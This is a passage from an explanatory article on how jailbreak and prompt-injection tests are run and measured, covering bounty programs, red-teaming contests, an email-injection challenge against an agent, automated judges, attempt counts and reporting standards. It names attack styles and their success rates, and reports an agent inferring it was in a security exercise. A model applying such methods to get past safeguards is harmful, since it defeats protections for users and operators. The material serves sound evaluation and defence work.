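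Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for each flaw they report, produce similar figures. Anthropic put Fable 5 through more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing before release without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, according to Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model*. The testers had different skills and access, and 1,000 hours divided among many people is not the same as 1,000 hours from one experienced team, so these figures don't mean that Fable 5 was over 150 times as hard to break as GPT-5.5.

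A model can also withstand universal jailbreaks and still fail in narrower ways. The security company 0DIN found that Fable 5 was vulnerable on its first day to 11 jailbreaks the company already knew, down from 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, calls the 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished testing.

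Automated searches have grown very large without replacing expert testers. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, along with human experts and outside testers. The AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, according to the security vendor Penligent. The institute therefore still had jailbreaks to find despite the large automated search, but this does not prove that the search missed any, because it may have overlapped with the institute's tests.

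Human and automated testers would be easier to compare by cost in money than by hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably. In July, identical tests jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than 300 dollars each but did not jailbreak Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why companies still pay for human attacks

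On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, the website that had hosted the 2025 contest, with a new indirect injection challenge. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI provided 300,000 dollars in prizes, more than seven times the 2025 total. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up attacks on agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. The most successful contestant on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. The new site offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in more people.

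Companies still pay for human attacks, which is good evidence that they find them useful, but not that people find more attacks than machines do. Human attacks also help build automated attackers. Gray Swan trained its agent, Shade, partly on techniques from the Arena, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If Shade learns the techniques contestants already know, companies will need contestants mainly to find new ones.

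### Contestants and ordinary attackers

A single successful contest entry proves that a motivated person can trigger the failure. In Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with a model protected by the company's classifiers, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Only one team passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

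Contests can't show how often ordinary attackers succeed, because contestants choose to enter, compete for prizes and can usually retry without losing an account. In the 2025 contest, they also saw the agent's conversation and knew the exact action to aim for, and Gray Swan asked companies to turn off their filters.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports a very different result from an open challenge that gave attackers much less help. Anyone could email an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, some impersonating an administrator or other authority, and the secret never leaked. If the emails had been independent attempts with the same chance of success, that chance would probably have been below 0.05%.

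The true risk could be higher. The agent had instructions not to reply, so most senders learned nothing from a failure, and senders averaged only about three emails each. After about 500 emails, the agent also inferred that it was probably part of a security exercise. For a time, it read emails in batches, and obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks. Irarrázaval later started a new conversation for each email.

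The invented shop's customers would differ from both groups. Unlike most of the people who emailed Irarrázaval's agent, they would see the assistant's replies, but they would not see its instructions. Most would not be attackers. The shop would have to check its conversations against its payment records to learn how often attackers succeed.

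## Studies of the measurements: judges, attempts and success rates

Two papers can report very different success rates for attacks that are equally effective. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a comparison is sound only if both rates accurately measure the same quantity. If one attack gets a single try and another gets fifty, their success rates measure different quantities, and comparing them is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

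In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues showed how much the judging method and the number of replies collected matter. They varied both while running eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) with the same 50 harmful requests.

### The judge

Nguyen and colleagues judged replies in three ways. Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each reply a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B follows the published StrongREJECT instructions to assess whether each reply is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives average success rates over the three targets.

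| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception, a fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to keyword matching and the classifier, and the worst according to the model judge. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies that the researchers reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English. These replies help explain the disagreement because they contain no refusal but don't help the attacker.

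The model judge counted many DeepInception successes where the classifier counted none, so it isn't always the strictest of the three. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the model judge against human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true rate for translation.

Studies that compare judges with people disagree about how good the judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks, all of which an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The study then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and they did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

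Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, got much better results from six common judging methods. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of replies in one test set and 95.2% in another. The HarmBench classifier, which appears in both studies, was 88.3% accurate on the first of these sets. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it was 45% accurate on one target model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate on another's.

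Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of replies. Mu's first set includes outright refusals, which are easy to judge, while the other study kept only replies that one judge had already labeled successes. Accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is when successes are rare. In Mu's second set, 73 of 330 replies were real successes, so a judge that labeled every reply a failure would have been 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate on that set, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

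The harder test is more relevant to search agents because they can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. In one example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false successes. Using more judges may not solve this, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Even the four-of-five rule in the Italian campaign against Anthropic's models could therefore miss mistakes that the judges share.

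Judges can also miss nearly every success. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight language models each sorted the same 900 replies into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. The share they called compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B found no compliant answers, labelling 128 that were compliant as evasions or refusals. It still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the replies, because most were refusals and both judges recognised them.

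The small judges often mistook harmful answers for evasions when the attack had presented the request as fiction or history. Readers can spot this error if the paper reports how often each judge used each label. The reference judge probably missed successful attacks too. In a small check, the estimated share of compliant answers was 27% to 28% based on human ratings, compared with 15% to 17% based on the reference judge's labels for the same replies.

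Even a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can make one look safer. If the true success rate is α, the rate that the judge reports will be, on average:

Reported rate = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures miscounted) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge catches 76% of successes on model A and counts 16% of failures as successes, it reports a 46% success rate. If it catches 90% of successes on model B and counts 30% of failures as successes, it reports 60%. Testers therefore need to measure a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

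Random variation in the judge's verdicts is another source of error. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero. They used only ten prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. Results also vary between newer judges. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard gave success rates about 30% apart on the same two models.

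The invented shop can avoid most of these problems when testing its refund limit by checking its payment records, but it would still need a judge for written advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are worse at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance than at recognising explicit harms such as violence.

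### The number of attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A paper that allows 100 attempts would therefore report a success rate of about 63% for this attack, compared with about 1% in a paper that allows one.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that Huang and colleagues had compared attack methods using unequal numbers of attempts. The new method had a success rate of 89% and GCG had 31%, but the new method could use the best of 392 replies to each request, while GCG got only one. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 replies would succeed 98% of the time.

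Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by giving both the same limit on replies. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, compared with 32% for DeepInception. The rewriting attack could collect up to 25 replies per request from five separate searches, while DeepInception had one reply. When each could collect up to five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% of requests and the rewriting attack on 16%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

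Repeating a harmful request can work without any attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 unchanged and collected one reply to each, none of their three judges counted a success. With 100 replies to each request, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the model judge. The researchers' own informal reading put it at about 42%. A model that refuses once may therefore comply if someone keeps asking, so a new attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

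The gap between 100% and 42% also shows how a judge's mistakes build up over many replies, so a judge that looks accurate on single replies can be useless for picking the best of 100. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed replies as successes, and its mistakes are independent, 100 replies to a request will produce at least one false success 63% of the time, even if the model never complies.

The 63% figure for real successes also assumes that every request is equally difficult. The table shows three sets of requests that all have an average success rate of 1% per attempt:

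| Chance of success per attempt | Requests with a success after 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63% |
| 2% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 43% |
| 100% for one request in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences by fitting a curve to the spread of success rates across requests. They then use results from n attempts per request to estimate the success rate after a larger number, N:

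Rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after n attempts) × (n/N)^a

The value a comes from the fitted curve and is small when many requests almost never succeed. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and a is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 84%. Assuming all requests are equally difficult would give more than 99.9%. In the researchers' tests, estimates for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

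Some attacks improve faster than others with repeated attempts. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random small changes to the text of a request did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A paper that reports results for only one number of attempts can't show this change in ranking.

### The attack settings

A named attack such as PAIR is really a family of attacks, because whoever runs it has to choose the instructions for the attacker model, the number of rounds and other settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR's three standard templates, one for each style of persuasion. They sent 100 harmful requests to two small models. After three rounds of refinement, the success rates were:

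| Template | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53% | 61% |
| Logical argument | 55% | 64% |
| Authority | 69% | 75% |
| At least one of the three | 88% | 93% |

A developer who fixed only what the authority template broke would miss 19 of the 100 requests on Mistral-7B and 18 on Qwen3-0.6B. The authority template did best here, although it was typically the weakest style in PAIR's original tests. Those tests used different models, so a ranking of templates on one model may not hold on another.

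The last row has an advantage, though, because it allows up to nine attempts per request, while each single template allows only three. When the total was held at three attempts on Mistral-7B, trying each template once broke 48% of requests, while using the authority template three times broke 69%. Maple and colleagues didn't test the authority template with nine attempts, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 88% came from using different templates.

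They recommend reporting every setting tested, the combined coverage, and the gap between the best result and the average. The gap can be very large. For bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a made-up code, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 81% of requests to Mistral-7B, but the average was 16%. Combined coverage was 100%, since each request had at least one setting that worked.

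### The set of requests

Some test sets contain requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 requests that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% in this category, but those rates counted answers to acceptable questions as successful attacks.

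Success rates can differ between collections of harmful requests. In Bin Safi's experiment, with the same attacks and judge, one model failed to refuse 58.1% of the time on requests from MaliciousInstruct and 42.8% of the time on requests from AdvBench. Adjusting for subject matter reduced the gap to 11.4 points, and the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### What a test with no successes can show

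Suppose the shop makes 300 independent attempts to get an improper refund and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives this limit quickly.

A success rate of 1% per attempt would still give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per attempt, and the shop would need roughly 5,800 trials without a successful attack to establish it.

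These limits hold only if the trials are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. As a rough correction, she divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the shop's 300 prompts came from 30 templates with ten versions each, and ρ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 158 independent prompts, and the limit would rise from 1% to nearly 2%.

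A search agent's messages aren't independent either, so Kaur counts the entire search as one trial, however many messages it contains. To get more trials, the tester has to start the search over.

A failed search is also weak evidence that a system is acceptable if the attacker would have failed, or succeeded, against almost any system. Suppose an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against the shop's assistant, the odds that the assistant is acceptable increase ninefold. If the attacker still breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also breaks 85% of acceptable ones, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Kaur recommends measuring how often the attacker succeeds against a system with a known weakness.

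These calculations apply only to the kinds of attack that the shop tried. If all 300 attempts were hard-luck stories, the assistant could obey fake refund settings 80% of the time and the test would still find no successes. Running another 3,000 hard-luck stories would lower the limit for hard-luck stories only. The 63% calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who switches to fake settings either, because the chance of success per attempt is then no longer 1%.

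Including a few examples of each kind helps very little. If three of the 300 attempts used fake settings and all three failed, the true success rate for fake settings could still be as high as 63%. The shop would have to test structured-policy exploits in large numbers and report those results separately.

### What a red-teaming report must state

Reports often don't say what their percentages measure. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which says the model gave a harmful reply to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic collected five replies to each prompt, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per reply.

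Bin Safi, Kaur, Maple and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues propose lists of facts to report. The table combines their main requirements, with invented entries for a test of the shop's assistant.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Model version, system prompt, temperature, tools and active filters |
| Requests | 50 improper refund requests, with their source and the rule each one breaks |
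| Definition of success | A refund above 20 dollars without staff approval |
| Judge | A program that reads the test payment records; for a model judge, its version, instructions, temperature and error rates against human labels |
| Attack | Fake refund settings, with every version tried and the results of each |
| Access | The attacker sees the assistant's replies but not its instructions |
| Attempts | Up to 20 per request, stopping at the first success |
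| Counts | Successes on 6 of 50 requests, in 912 attempts |
| Uncertainty | 12% of requests, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 24% |
| Baseline | The same requests in plain form, also with up to 20 attempts: 1 of 50 |
| Check on the attacker | 41 of 50 against a version of the assistant with a known weakness |
| Attacks not tried | Settings planted in product reviews or in the assistant's memory |
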